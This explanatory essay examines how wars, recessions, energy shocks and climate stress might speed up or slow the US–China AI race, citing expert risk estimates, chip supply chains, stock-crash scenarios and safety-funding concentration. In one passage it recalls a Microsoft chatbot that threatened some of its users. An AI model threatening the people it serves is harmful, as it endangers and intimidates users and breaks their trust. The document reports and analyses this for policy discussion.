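# How Wars, Economic Shocks and Climate Stress Could Change the AI Race

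## The question and the background it needs

Companies and governments, above all in the United States and China, are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). If a war, a recession or a run of failed harvests hit during this race, would they go faster, take more care, or carry on much as before?

It isn't obvious how a crisis would change the AI race, because its effects can conflict. A war can persuade a defence ministry to spend more on AI, but it can also raise the price of electricity for data centres. People frightened by a crisis may demand stricter rules for a dangerous technology, but their government may be frightened enough to set those rules aside in the name of national survival. The question became practical in February 2026, when a war in the Gulf set off an energy shock, but people who worry about long-run risks were arguing over it years earlier.

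### Terms

An AI race is a competition between companies or states to develop more capable AI first, in which a competitor that spends time on safety can fall behind. Ordinary commercial rivalry becomes a race in this sense when a rival may pull ahead during an extra month of testing.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, gave a panel of 272 experts a similar definition, called "competitive dynamics", in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts gave ratings and reasons anonymously, read one another's reasons, and could revise their ratings over three rounds. On average, the experts put the chance that competitive dynamics would cause catastrophic harm within five years at 16.6 percent if organisations and governments added no new AI-specific precautions. With pragmatic precautions, the estimate fell to between 5 and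 10 percent. These estimates are opinions, and "catastrophic" covered less extreme harm than the word suggests, including a financial loss of $100 billion. Still, of the 24 risks in the survey, only dangerous capabilities in AI systems scored as high on average severity.

A stressor is a pressure from outside AI, such as drought, war, recession or an energy shortage. Instability is the political or economic disorder that a stressor may cause, such as conflict, failing institutions, a financial crisis or riots after a failed harvest. War can be either. For an AI company in California, a distant war that raises fuel prices is a stressor. The two terms are kept separate because a stressor doesn't always cause instability. Many countries get through droughts and recessions with their governments intact.

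Whether they do depends partly on state fragility, which means a government's weak ability to keep order, raise revenue and provide services. In 2022, for example, Sri Lanka defaulted on its debt, violent protests followed, and the president lost office. *An entire category of risks is undervalued by EA*, a forum post from the same year by a member of the effective altruism movement (whose members try to work out how to do the most good), connects that crisis to the pandemic and to Russia's invasion of Ukraine, during which world wheat prices rose by 60 percent in about a year and a half. Such accounts can easily overstate the disruption. The post puts the disrupted share of world wheat and barley exports at a third, but a reader replied that the actual fall was nearer 4 percent, and someone conceded in a further comment that it was below a third.

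The last term, risk factor, comes from the study of existential catastrophes, events that would destroy humanity or its long-term potential. A risk factor makes such a catastrophe more likely without itself causing one. The philosopher Toby Ord explained the idea in an early 2020 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*. He measures a risk factor by how far the total chance of an existential catastrophe would fall if the factor were removed from the coming century. Ord put that total at one in six, and he guessed that abolishing war between great powers would reduce it by about a tenth, or one chance in 60. For climate change, which he called "a stressor on national and international relations", he guessed between 0.1 and 1 percent.

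Ord offered these numbers as rough guesses, and nobody should rely on them. The test itself is more useful because it lets us compare a direct danger, such as an asteroid, with an indirect one, such as hostility between the United States and China. Ord also warned about the main way to misuse the idea, which is to present almost any worthy cause as a risk factor by telling a long enough story about it.

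### The security dilemma

Some arguments about shocks and AI depend on the security dilemma, an older idea from international relations. One side takes a step to defend itself, the other cannot tell that the step is defensive, and it responds in a way that makes both less safe.

Suppose two neighbouring governments have no wish to attack each other. One fears cyberattacks and pays for a powerful AI model to find the holes in its own software, but the same model can find holes in its neighbour's software. The neighbour's officials cannot inspect the model or know what the first government intends, so they order one too. The first government now has more reason to be afraid than it had at the start.

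*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that AI could make this dilemma unusually severe. Inspectors cannot count AI capability the way they count missiles and aircraft, and even developers' own tests of it are imprecise, so two governments may reach quite different conclusions about who is ahead. Some writers also expect that the first state to reach superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could dominate all the others. A government that believes this has little reason to wait to see what its rival intends.

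### Who is racing in December 2026

American companies currently make the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier models. The strongest publicly available ones come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Chinese laboratories such as Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba are some months behind, and many of their best models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts how many days open-weight models took to match scores that proprietary models had reached earlier. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind by this measure, and Ergo, from the American company Amazon, was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a lag of about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete, and cites a figure of four months from the research group Epoch AI.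 The lag is longer in cyber skills. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index, matched the score that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

These figures only approximate the gap between the United States and China, because they compare open models with closed ones, some open models are American, and a laboratory may have better models than those it has released. But if the lead (the gap in capability between the first and second competitors) is between three and seven months, it is shorter than most recessions and many wars. A shock that stalled only the leader could in principle eliminate it.

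The two governments behind the companies compete and negotiate at the same time. In September 2026, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported a first agreement between the American and Chinese presidents. At their meeting in Shenzhen in November, they also agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions that use AI. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent insists that competition will not affect this second agreement. He also calls the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers are already using. The security dilemma begins here because a strategist in Beijing could make the same argument about a Chinese lead.

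In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) saw the curbs as a test of a fragile détente.

Some researchers question whether the United States and China are racing. In *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, Liu and Widder (2026) compare the American alarm over the Chinese model DeepSeek in January 2025 with the alarm over the Soviet satellite Sputnik in 1957, and ask how real the race is. Rendall and colleagues see no clear sign, at least in public, that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They add that the United States has not consistently acted as if it were racing either, since it has let Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, sell its H200 chip to China under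 certain conditions.

Their doubt is about what governments are aiming for, since companies are clearly competing. If Beijing is not yet racing to superintelligence, a shock could start that race rather than just speed it up. Rendall and colleagues have a similar fear, that Chinese leaders may feel compelled to race if enough Americans insist that China already is.

### What the builders need

A shock can reach an AI company through its enemies or through its suppliers. Training and running a frontier model takes chips, electricity, capital and skilled people, so a shock that cuts off any one of them can slow the work, even if nobody intends it to.

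Chips are the most exposed. American companies design most of the leading AI processors, but factories in Taiwan make a large share of the world's advanced chips, and South Korean companies make most of the specialised memory the processors need. China claims Taiwan, and South Korea borders nuclear-armed North Korea. A war in either place would disrupt the supply of chips to AI developers almost everywhere. China is hardly safer, though its position is different. The most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese buyers can get with a licence is the H200, which Bessent describes as second-tier. He told reporters that they have ordered few because China is trying to build its own chip industry, which he thinks is probably many years behind.

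Electricity is a more local matter, since a shortage on one country's grid does not necessarily affect data centres on another's. It has still become a contest between countries. In *The Race to Power AI*, an article in the Chinese state magazine *Beijing Review*, Li (2026) asks whether the American or the Chinese energy strategy will be more effective.

Builders need capital to pay for the other inputs years before revenue arrives, so they depend on investors staying confident for a long time. Skilled workers are scarce and take a long time to train, and a war or visa ban can keep them from moving to where the work is.

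Governments have started to treat compute, the chips and data centres used for AI, as a matter of national power. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, argue that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power and that democracies have only a short time to pull ahead. Officials who share that belief will probably not leave compute to the market in a crisis. They may protect it from a recession while letting other industries suffer.

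### The causal chain

Put together, most claims about shocks and AI have the same skeleton:

1. A stressor causes instability. A drought, a recession or a war leads to conflict, weakens institutions or sets off a financial crisis.
2. Instability changes rivalry, budgets and rules. Governments become more or less hostile to one another, money moves towards AI or away from it, and legislators tighten or loosen the law.
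3. Rivalry, budgets and rules change the speed and safety of AI. Builders release models sooner or later than they would have, after more testing or less.

*An entire category of risks is undervalued by EA* traces the whole chain from global crises to AI development. Climate change, pandemics and wars strain supplies of food, water and energy, which leads to conflict and extremist governments. Conflict advances military AI research, and international tension makes it harder to agree on AI rules. The post describes the likelihood of any specific outcome as tenuous and speculative, which is fair.

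Each link could also have the opposite effect. People who have lost a harvest may fight over what is left, or they may be too poor and busy to fight. A government in a financial crisis may spend heavily on AI as a way out, or it may be unable to afford to. The effect of sharper rivalry on safety also varies, because two governments that frighten each other sometimes end up talking, as Washington and Beijing did in the autumn of 2026. Evidence that a stressor causes instability is therefore not enough to establish how it will affect AI.

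A further problem is that a scenario requiring several unlikely events is itself very unlikely. Ord pointed out to 80,000 Hours that two independent events with a one in 100 chance each will coincide only once in 10,000 times. But he also said the stress need not be extreme to matter. A moderate amount of climate change, by weakening governments and international bodies for decades, might raise the largest risks, including AI, by about a tenth. Much of the later disagreement is about whether to expect a rare disaster that sets off another or a steady pressure that makes everything slightly worse.

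The effect can also run the other way, from AI to instability. In *Great power conflict*, 80,000 Hours warns that rapid progress in AI could make a war between great powers more likely. Rendall and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. Automated weapons leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. Uncertainty about who is stronger can lead both sides to expect victory. A government that sees its rival close to a decisive advantage may be tempted to strike first, although Rendall and colleagues doubt that one nuclear power would lightly attack another over a data centre. They also expect an AI race to raise the odds that a crisis over Taiwan ends in war, and such a war would in turn cut off the supply of chips.

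This makes cause and effect easy to confuse. If hostility between two countries and their spending on AI rise in the same year, the hostility may have prompted the spending, the spending may have alarmed the other side, or a change of government may have caused both. Stressors that clearly originate outside AI help separate cause from effect. AI laboratories do not cause monsoons to fail, so if a failed monsoon is linked to later changes in AI spending, the spending cannot have caused the monsoon to fail. This is one reason research on drought and civil war is relevant to an argument about technology companies.

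### Three views

Some people expect shocks to make matters worse because fear and rivalry push governments and companies to build faster and give up safety measures that seem to slow them down. Others expect roughly the opposite, because shocks take away the money, chips and electricity that AI needs, or scare people into accepting rules they would have refused in calmer years. A third group thinks outside shocks change little, because commercial competition and technical progress set the pace of AI and most crises pass before they alter either.

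## The case that instability speeds the race and weakens safety

Most people who have argued in detail that shocks make the AI race more dangerous write for the effective altruism movement. They came to the subject by asking whether war and climate change are worth working on if AI and engineered pandemics are greater dangers. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022), warns that climate change could destabilise society and worsen other threats, including AI.

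### How big the effect could be

Later writers rely on Ord's figure of a tenth for great-power war, from *The Precipice* (2020). That is a tenth of his one-in-six estimate of total existential risk, or about 1.7 percentage points, though it is easy to misread as ten.

The figure also measures only how much the risk would fall if war became impossible, not how much a war would add. Ord told 80,000 Hours that the risk would fall because countries would cooperate more and build fewer weapons, and the threat of war alone discourages both. An actual war would presumably do more damage. *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor* (poppinfresh, 2022), a forum analysis by a researcher who did most of the work at the charity Founders Pledge, estimates about a 35 percent chance of a serious, direct war between great powers by 2100. If all of Ord's 1.7 points came from futures in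 which such a war happens, the war would add nearly five points to the risk in those futures.

The same analysis puts the chance of an existential disaster from great-power war at 1 to 2 percent. This is only weak support for Ord, because the model leaves out the effects of tension when there is no war. poppinfresh thought those effects were real but was too unsure of them to give a number. They include most of what matters for an AI race in peacetime.

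Before writing *An entire category of risks is undervalued by EA*, Richard Ren guessed in a post on climate resilience that climate change would multiply existential risks by at least ten, and he called this conservative. A reader objected that this was a 900 percent increase, about 90 times the effect of great-power war by Ord's figures, and implausible even for extreme warming. Ren conceded the point, explaining that he had been thinking of dangers with a 0.1 or 1 percent chance, and agreed that it would be ridiculous to multiply a 10 percent risk from AI into a certainty. He cut his estimate to a 10 percent increase.

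The new number is nearly as uncertain as the old one. Ren took it from Ord's estimate for great-power war, although Ord's guess for climate change was lower. Ord's numbers are also hard to reconcile. He puts the risk from AI at 10%. If climate stress raised that risk by a tenth, as he suggested it might, this effect alone would add one percentage point, which is the top of his range for climate change. He also said he was just sketching combinations of numbers and found it hard to see how they would work.

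McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, would lower that chance by about one percentage point. On these figures, a crisis that brought superintelligence forward by two years would do slightly more harm than all the risk Ord attributes to great-power war. A crisis that delayed it by two years would reduce the risk by a similar amount. McAleese calls his estimates very uncertain, but if he is even roughly right, a shock could matter even if it changed the pace of AI only slightly.

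### Why many weak links might add up

Thomas Kwa, one of Ren's readers, thought the chain from climate change to an AI catastrophe was too long to be a major source of risk. Ren's fullest reply is in *Systemic Cascading Risks*, a 2022 forum post. He argues that societies are networks, in which a shock hits several points at once and spreads along many routes rather than a single chain, so the failure of one route doesn't stop the others.

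Simple arithmetic supports him. Suppose a crisis could lead to a worse outcome with AI by ten routes, each with a one in 100 chance of happening. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6 percent. But the same arithmetic applies to routes by which a crisis makes AI safer, so counting only the harmful ones gives too pessimistic a picture.

Food is Ren's best example of a cascade. Egypt got about 85 percent of its imported wheat from Russia and Ukraine when the war between them began in 2022. In the months that followed, Indonesia temporarily banned palm oil exports, Malaysia banned chicken exports, and India banned wheat exports after a heatwave damaged its crop. Each government was trying to protect its own people, but together the bans made the shortage worse. Governments could plausibly ban exports of AI chips for the same reason, with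 the same result.

The example shows that shocks spread through trade, which few people doubt, but it doesn't show that they affect AI policy. Some of Ren's other evidence is also weaker than it first appeared. He wrote that climate change would create about 216 million refugees by 2050, then accepted the correction that the World Bank figure is for people who move within their own countries. Internal migration can cause serious problems, but it gives governments less reason to resent each other. Researchers also dispute how much environmental stress causes conflict.

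Academics have a related idea, the polycrisis, in which crises in several systems feed one another and do more harm together than they would separately. The Cascade Institute, a Canadian research centre, describes a world under such stresses, including slow growth with high inflation, heavy debt, a return to protectionism, and political institutions losing legitimacy. The last two seem most relevant to AI, because protectionist governments are more likely to treat chips and models as national assets, and a government with little legitimacy will struggle to impose costly rules on powerful companies.

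Ord acknowledged to 80,000 Hours that researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk think climate change is a much bigger existential risk than he does, largely because of such indirect effects. He wanted to see their most frightening cases worked out. The polycrisis view is hard to test because almost any bad event fits it after the fact. It helps to take the mechanisms one at a time and ask what we would expect to see if each were operating.

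### Fear of the rival

A government that thinks war is likely will pay more for weapons and accept more risk in building them, even if it never fights. As poppinfresh points out, the United States built the first nuclear weapons during the Second World War, but the missiles and submarines that carry them across the world came later, when the two superpowers feared each other without fighting directly.

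Ren expects the same of military AI. Fear raises military budgets, and armies want armed drones and AI for intelligence work because they are cheap and effective. On safety, he adds that armies usually keep a person in control of an autonomous weapon, but the side that is losing a war has a growing incentive to give the weapon more autonomy. Some theories of international relations predict similar gambles from a great power that expects to decline.

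If fear speeds the race and weakens safety, then after a scare both rival countries should increase military spending on AI faster than military spending in general, and shorten testing periods for new weapons. A rise in spending that began before the scare must have another cause. In 2022, poppinfresh didn't think military AI was in an arms race yet, because it was still a small part of military budgets.

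Frightened states also invest in defences, which might prevent more accidents than the new weapons cause, and poppinfresh acknowledges that a tenser world could be safer on balance.

Another gap in the argument is that companies, not armies, build the frontier models. Fear between states can speed up frontier AI only if it affects those companies through contracts, subsidies, looser rules or their executives' beliefs. Racing between companies can hurt safety. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord recalls how Microsoft tried to take the search market from Google with a powerful chatbot that threatened some of its users. He worried that competition between the two companies would push laboratories into riskier releases, increase resistance to useful regulation and make it harder to stop if a system looked dangerous. This is good evidence that racing weakens safety, but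 because a commercial opportunity set off the race, it isn't evidence that instability causes racing.

### Short horizons and limited attention

Most safety work costs money now and brings benefits later, if at all. A leader who may lose power within months, or a company that may run out of cash, has little reason to wait for those benefits. McAleese comes close to this argument when he warns that war, climate change and poverty could make "hasty and reckless action" more likely, though he doesn't say much about how. One sign of this effect would be companies and agencies bringing release dates forward and cutting long-term safety research before they cut products. The pattern would be strongest where the leaders' own survival is in doubt. If secure governments and rich companies do the same things at the same time, fear of losing power or running out of cash is probably not the reason.

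Officials' attention is limited too, and Ord stresses this limit when he discusses climate change. When an interviewer from 80,000 Hours suggested that climate change mostly distracts people, he replied that the word made it sound too harmless. He said climate change uses up some of countries' limited capacity for international cooperation, which governments could otherwise use on other shared problems.

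The signs of inattention would differ from those of fear. AI bills would stall without being voted down, posts at safety institutes would stay vacant, and regulators would miss their own deadlines. Officials who understood AI would be moved to the ministry handling the emergency. None of this would speed up AI development, and it would weaken safety only because AI kept advancing while the rules stayed the same.

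Covid-19 gives this mechanism some support. Ord had expected a clear and present danger to unite people, but in his 2024 talk he said the unity lasted only a few months before national and political divisions returned. Biosecurity specialists had expected governments to overspend on pandemic preparation and then lose interest. Instead, spending was disappointing from the start in Britain and worse in the United States. If a pandemic doesn't persuade governments to prepare for the next one, it seems unlikely to leave them with much energy for AI.

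### The hope that AI will solve the crisis

People in trouble may also want AI more. McAleese suggests that it would be harder to argue for slowing down a risky but potentially beneficial technology if humanity were suffering from severe climate change and "desperate to try anything that might solve the problem". This has some logic. A superintelligence that did what people wanted could help with almost any problem, including other existential risks, so the gamble of building one becomes more attractive as those risks look worse.

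By McAleese's own figures, hurrying would usually be a bad gamble. He estimates that natural disasters, nuclear war, climate change and similar dangers together add about 0.003 percentage points of existential risk a year, while a year of extra alignment research removes about one point. Waiting a year therefore removes about 300 times as much risk as it adds. The case for hurrying is stronger when the other danger comes from technologies such as engineered pathogens, whose existential risk he puts at about 8 percent over the century, but a drought or a debt crisis doesn't belong in that group. A government might still hurry because, like most governments, it cares more about hunger or unemployment this year than about existential risk.

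This mechanism should be among the easiest to spot, because politicians would publicly name the drought, the debt or the energy shortage as the reason for an AI programme. They would also exempt the programme from reviews that applied to others, and subsidies would grow fastest in the countries that the crisis hit hardest. But the countries most exposed to crop failure and debt are mostly not the ones building the most capable models, so the hope would have to take hold in the United States or China to change the race much.

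### The loss of channels for negotiation

If relations between major powers broke down, they would also find it harder to agree on any restraint. McAleese favours slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones, and he thinks this may require a peaceful political climate. He therefore advises adopting the strategies that need the most cooperation "while peace lasts".

Ren extends the argument to domestic law. He writes that any lasting solution for the most advanced AI would probably involve both the United States and China, and that nationalism, refugee politics or proxy wars could make them trust each other less. That distrust could weaken domestic safety rules in both countries, because legislators don't want to hold back their own companies while the other side gets ahead. A reader of *An entire category of risks is undervalued by EA* similarly worried that geopolitical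 turmoil could cancel the whole effect of a hard-won AI rule.

The record on arms control gives some reason for concern. poppinfresh cites reports that the United States and Russia held up a treaty on lethal autonomous weapons. In 2024 Ord noted that the last major nuclear treaty between the two countries was due to expire in February 2026, and that they would have to negotiate a replacement while fighting a proxy war. But he also pointed to a loss of funding. The MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45 percent of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, pulled out, and experts had to leave the field just when governments needed their help.

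The AI safety channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 offers a fairly clean test of whether outside shocks disrupt safety cooperation. It would support that mechanism if a clash over something unrelated, such as Taiwan or tariffs, led either government to suspend the channel, and count against it if officials kept meeting through the clash. If the channel closed over a dispute about AI itself, we would learn little about the effect of outside shocks.

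### Damage that outlasts the crisis

Ren's most ambitious claim is that some of these effects won't fade when a crisis ends. Drawing on the philosopher William MacAskill, he argues that technologies and institutions are easy to shape when they are new and hard to change later. He also believes that abundance encourages generosity, while fear tends to produce authoritarian and violent values. If people build the first very powerful AI systems during a decade of scarcity and conflict, they may build those values in, and later generations may be unable to remove them.

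This is the most speculative part of the case. Ren says much more research is needed on how values became locked into past technologies and how to prevent this, and he makes no strong claims about how likely any of his pathways are. A more modest version, which is easier to check, is that governments would grant AI developers emergency exemptions during a crisis, for surveillance or untested weapons, and leave them in force for years after it ended.

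## The case that instability slows the race or opens room for rules

A crisis could also leave AI companies with fewer allies and short of money, chips or electricity. Some people who worry about AI therefore expect a crash to slow its development. A few would welcome one because companies short of cash may struggle to fight off regulation.

### A fall in AI shares

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, makes the financial case in *AI stocks could crash. And that could have implications for AI safety* (2024). By his figures, Nvidia's share price fell 60 percent in 2022 and more than half in both 2018 and 2020, although the 2020 fall was nearer 40 percent at closing prices. From option prices, he estimated a 15 percent chance that Nvidia would lose half its value within a year. A reader who used a different options-market measure got about 5 percent.

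A recession, higher interest rates or a geopolitical crisis could start a crash. So could AI revenue merely failing to double in a year. Investors would then have less money for AI, and start-ups without revenue might fail. Todd expected this to cause a "modest lengthening of AI timelines", meaning a longer wait for AI that transforms the economy. He guessed that a 50 percent fall in AI shares would delay such AI by a couple of years.

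Nvidia has since come close to such a fall. Its shares lost 47.5 percent between 6 October and 20 November 2026, according to *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026). The technology-heavy Nasdaq index lost 17.9 percent. But most of the known causes came from inside the industry. For the worst week up to 11 November, *Nvidia Just Had Its Worst 5 Days Since 2022* (Ehsan, 2026) lists a board investigation into Nvidia's chief executive, a report that billions of dollars of chips had reached China, and a high inflation figure. *U.S. stocks tank as AI sell-off deepens ahead of Nvidia earnings* (Xinhua, 2026) describes a day when Nvidia fell 4 percent even though oil became cheaper as shipping through the Strait of Hormuz recovered. The slump is therefore better evidence of how a crash affects AI than of how a war or an energy shock does.

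So far, instability has not stopped a leading developer from raising money. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion from its first public share sale that November and another $26 billion privately, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

### Compute already on the way

Even a large fall in investment would take time to slow AI. A reader of Todd's newsletter argued that a bust would slow AI much more than the dot-com bust slowed the internet, because AI progress depends on exponential growth in compute and better algorithms, which depend on exponential growth in money and staff. Todd agreed, provided that investment fell a long way and stayed down. But he pointed out that past investment had already "baked in" a lot of compute growth, so cuts might not take effect for a couple of years, and by then further advances might have attracted new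 money. The reader changed his mind about one danger to the industry, a spiral in which lower investment leads to weaker models, which lead to even less investment.

Todd had also thought that share prices could crash without investment falling much, because the largest technology companies have steady revenue from their other businesses. He qualified this in the later exchange, noting that their capital spending had grown relative to revenue and that more of the money for compute seemed to be borrowed. Lenders who lose confidence can stop a project that would have continued if the company had funded it with its own money.

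Some other shocks would take effect sooner. A blockade of Taiwan would cut off the supply of new chips but leave existing ones running. A serious power shortage could shut down data centres the same week.

### A weaker industry

The political argument is that a crash would give regulators an opening. Remmelt (2025), in *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, expects executives to be too distracted and short of funds to resist coordinated efforts to restrict them, journalists to turn against the companies, and the public to be angry about the wasted money. Remmelt, a campaigner who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum under his first name, would rather prepare for a crash than for a "warning shot", an AI accident bad enough to frighten people into action, because such an accident might kill many people and would mean that AI was already very powerful. Even then, the industry might find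 backing for supposedly safer models.

He doubts that people in AI safety could use the opening. Many have taken positions inside institutions, few know how to build coalitions or organise civil disobedience, and their warnings about powerful AI would sound ridiculous just after AI had disappointed people. He wants donors to fund a separate movement led by experienced organisers. He mentions artists, privacy campaigners, environmentalists and families targeted by deepfakes as people who are already angry.

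The post is vague about which rules such a movement should demand. In an earlier forum discussion, *If AI is in a bubble and the bubble bursts* (2024), Remmelt suggested premarket approval, which would require developers to design models for stated uses and have independent auditors check their safety tests. Another participant wanted to use the lull in lobbying to win international treaties and controls on large models.

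Todd expects a crash to make policy harder to change for some years. People who had warned about AI would look like alarmists who had fallen for a bubble, and the issue would lose its urgency. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected that campaigners who want AI companies to fail should have nothing to fear from a crash. Todd replied that this would depend on why the companies failed. Campaigners could look good if the cause was accidents they had predicted, but silly if the products just took longer to sell than investors had hoped.

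Todd and Remmelt disagree less than they seem to. Both think a crash would make people less afraid of extremely capable AI. Remmelt hopes to use anger about harms people can already see, such as lost work and deepfakes. So a crash might make it easier to pass laws on those harms but harder to pass laws meant to prevent a catastrophe.

### The Vanderbilt proposals

The most detailed plan for a crash fits that pattern. Ramzanali (2026), in *After the AI Crash*, a paper from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, takes its main lesson from the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law that followed the 2008 financial crisis. Congress put the law together quickly, and the largest banks are now bigger than they were before the crisis. Asad Ramzanali wants Congress to debate its response to an AI crash before one happens. He opposes bailouts and makes eight proposals:

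1. Ban circular equity financing if it helps cause the crash. In these deals, a chip or cloud company buys shares in an AI developer, which spends the money on the investor's products. Congress would also make companies disclose how they finance data centres, and end state and local subsidies.
2. Prosecute any fraud behind the crash, which is a job for the Justice Department.
3. Buy data centres cheaply from failed companies and turn them into a public cloud.
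4. Keep funding AI research for public purposes, such as medicine and weather forecasting, if companies stop.
5. Expand unemployment insurance, drop work requirements for benefits, give laid-off digital workers government jobs and limit workplace surveillance.
6. Separate the companies that make AI models from those that own chips and data centres, much as the Glass-Steagall Act separated commercial and investment banks in 1933.
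7. Regulate general-purpose models, cloud computing and chips as utilities, and create a federal agency to do it.
8. Ban advertising, prices and wages that companies tailor to individuals by collecting data on them.

None of these would make a developer test a model for dangerous capabilities. The public cloud and the research money would sustain some AI work that a crash might have stopped.

Separating AI developers from chip and cloud businesses would probably slow the race most. Nvidia would have to sell its stakes in AI developers, Alphabet would probably give up Google Cloud and its chip division, and OpenAI would leave its data-centre ventures. Ramzanali argues that chip and cloud companies would then have much less reason to subsidise AI. But he is trying to prevent another crash, and any extra time for safety research would be a side effect.

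He and Remmelt are mostly thinking of a crash that the AI industry brings on itself. If a war or an energy shock caused the crash instead, voters would have less reason to blame AI companies, and officials might treat the companies as victims.

The crash might also have to be very deep, because an industry can lose a large part of its market value and still have plenty of money for lobbyists. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt stood to win $25,000 from a forum member called Marcus if the market crashed by the end of 2026, and to lose $5,000 if it didn't. The bet defined a crash as at least two of three things: annual revenue below $1.6 billion at OpenAI, annual revenue below $400 million at Anthropic, or quarterly data-centre revenue below $8.5 billion at Nvidia. By Ramzanali's figures, OpenAI earned $13 billion in 2025 and Anthropic $4 billion.

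### Who pays for safety

A crash could also cut funding for safety research. Todd warned that many of the donors who pay for it hold shares in AI companies. Their other investments would probably fall at the same time, so their wealth might halve.

The funding is highly concentrated. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), updated on 1 November, lists 13 funders that together expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounts for about $1 billion of that. Its exact share is uncertain because the $1 billion covers all catastrophic risks and some money appears under two funders. But most of Coefficient's money comes from one couple, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Moskovitz is also funding $29 million of the $63 million in grants from the main 2026 round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another funder on the list.

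Jack Lewars, who advises large donors, calls a single dominant funder a "single point of failure" in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (2026). He points to the damage in 2022 when the foundation attached to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, even though it supplied a fairly small part of the money. He says Coefficient Giving gives at least ten times as much to AI safety as almost any other funder. On Manifund's figures for 2026, the gap between the largest funders is smaller, with $250 million expected from the OpenAI Foundation and $200 million from Longview Philanthropy.

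The newer money may be even more exposed to AI shares. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI. Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the November share sale price, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). Only part of that will go to AI safety. Many employees who might also give cannot sell or donate most of their shares until next spring, and a fall in the share price before then would reduce the value of their gifts.

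Selling AI shares now would protect donors from a crash. But Todd estimates that if AI transforms the economy, AI shares could do about ten times as well as the wider market, so donors who had sold would have much less to give when safety work mattered most. Donors who keep their shares will have more money if AI advances quickly and less if it stalls, which matches the need reasonably well. In a crash, however, share prices would fall at once, while compute that companies had already paid for would keep arriving for a year or two, so safety groups could lose funding well before AI slowed down.

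Bouchard (2025), in *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, is confident that funding won't dry up. Recent growth in giving lends this some support. Coefficient gave about $409 million in 2025, and even half of its 2026 budget would exceed that. Past donations would also be safer in a crash in AI shares than they were in the FTX collapse. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* cites the view that nobody would claw back donations from legitimately earned Anthropic shares, whereas FTX grants were clawed back.

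Safety teams inside AI companies might be in more danger during a bust. Ramzanali expects the largest technology companies to respond to one by pausing research spending, among other things. Chris Leong, commenting on Todd's post, thought a crash might even make the race worse if companies felt they could no longer go slowly.

### If the follower keeps going

A slowdown gives safety researchers more time only if everyone near the frontier slows down. Suppose American developers have a four-month lead and stall for a year, while Chinese developers continue at their old speed. The Chinese developers catch up after four months and then push the frontier forward. The world has gained four months instead of twelve, and the race is closer than before.

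China may be less vulnerable to a crash. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* (December 2025), Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute says Chinese policy and investment concentrate on using AI in factories, logistics and public services rather than on frontier models for their own sake. This focus also makes it less certain that China would take over the lead, because a country that mostly wants AI for its factories may not spend what it takes to advance frontier models when no rival is ahead of it.

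Within the United States, a crash would probably hurt weaker companies most. Readers of *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* on the forum LessWrong expected the technology giants to survive and buy failed laboratories. That could leave fewer competitors and give the richest company a longer lead, which it could use for more testing.

Compute would also be cheaper for companies that survived a slump. One reader pointed out that companies can cut training budgets quickly, but data centres need years of use to pay for themselves, so a slump would leave a surplus of compute. Remmelt found this worrying, because researchers could spend about three years using cheap chips to look for more efficient kinds of AI. Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton, whose work the Bulletin cites, doubts that three-year-old chips would let newcomers challenge companies that can afford the latest ones.

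### If the state steps in

A government rescue could cancel the slowdown. Karthik Tadepalli, replying to Remmelt on the Effective Altruism Forum, thought competition with China would lead even a normal American government to strongly support its AI companies. Remmelt disagreed, but said he might change his mind if military contracts grew quickly or if the government provided money on the scale of the $280 billion CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chipmaking.

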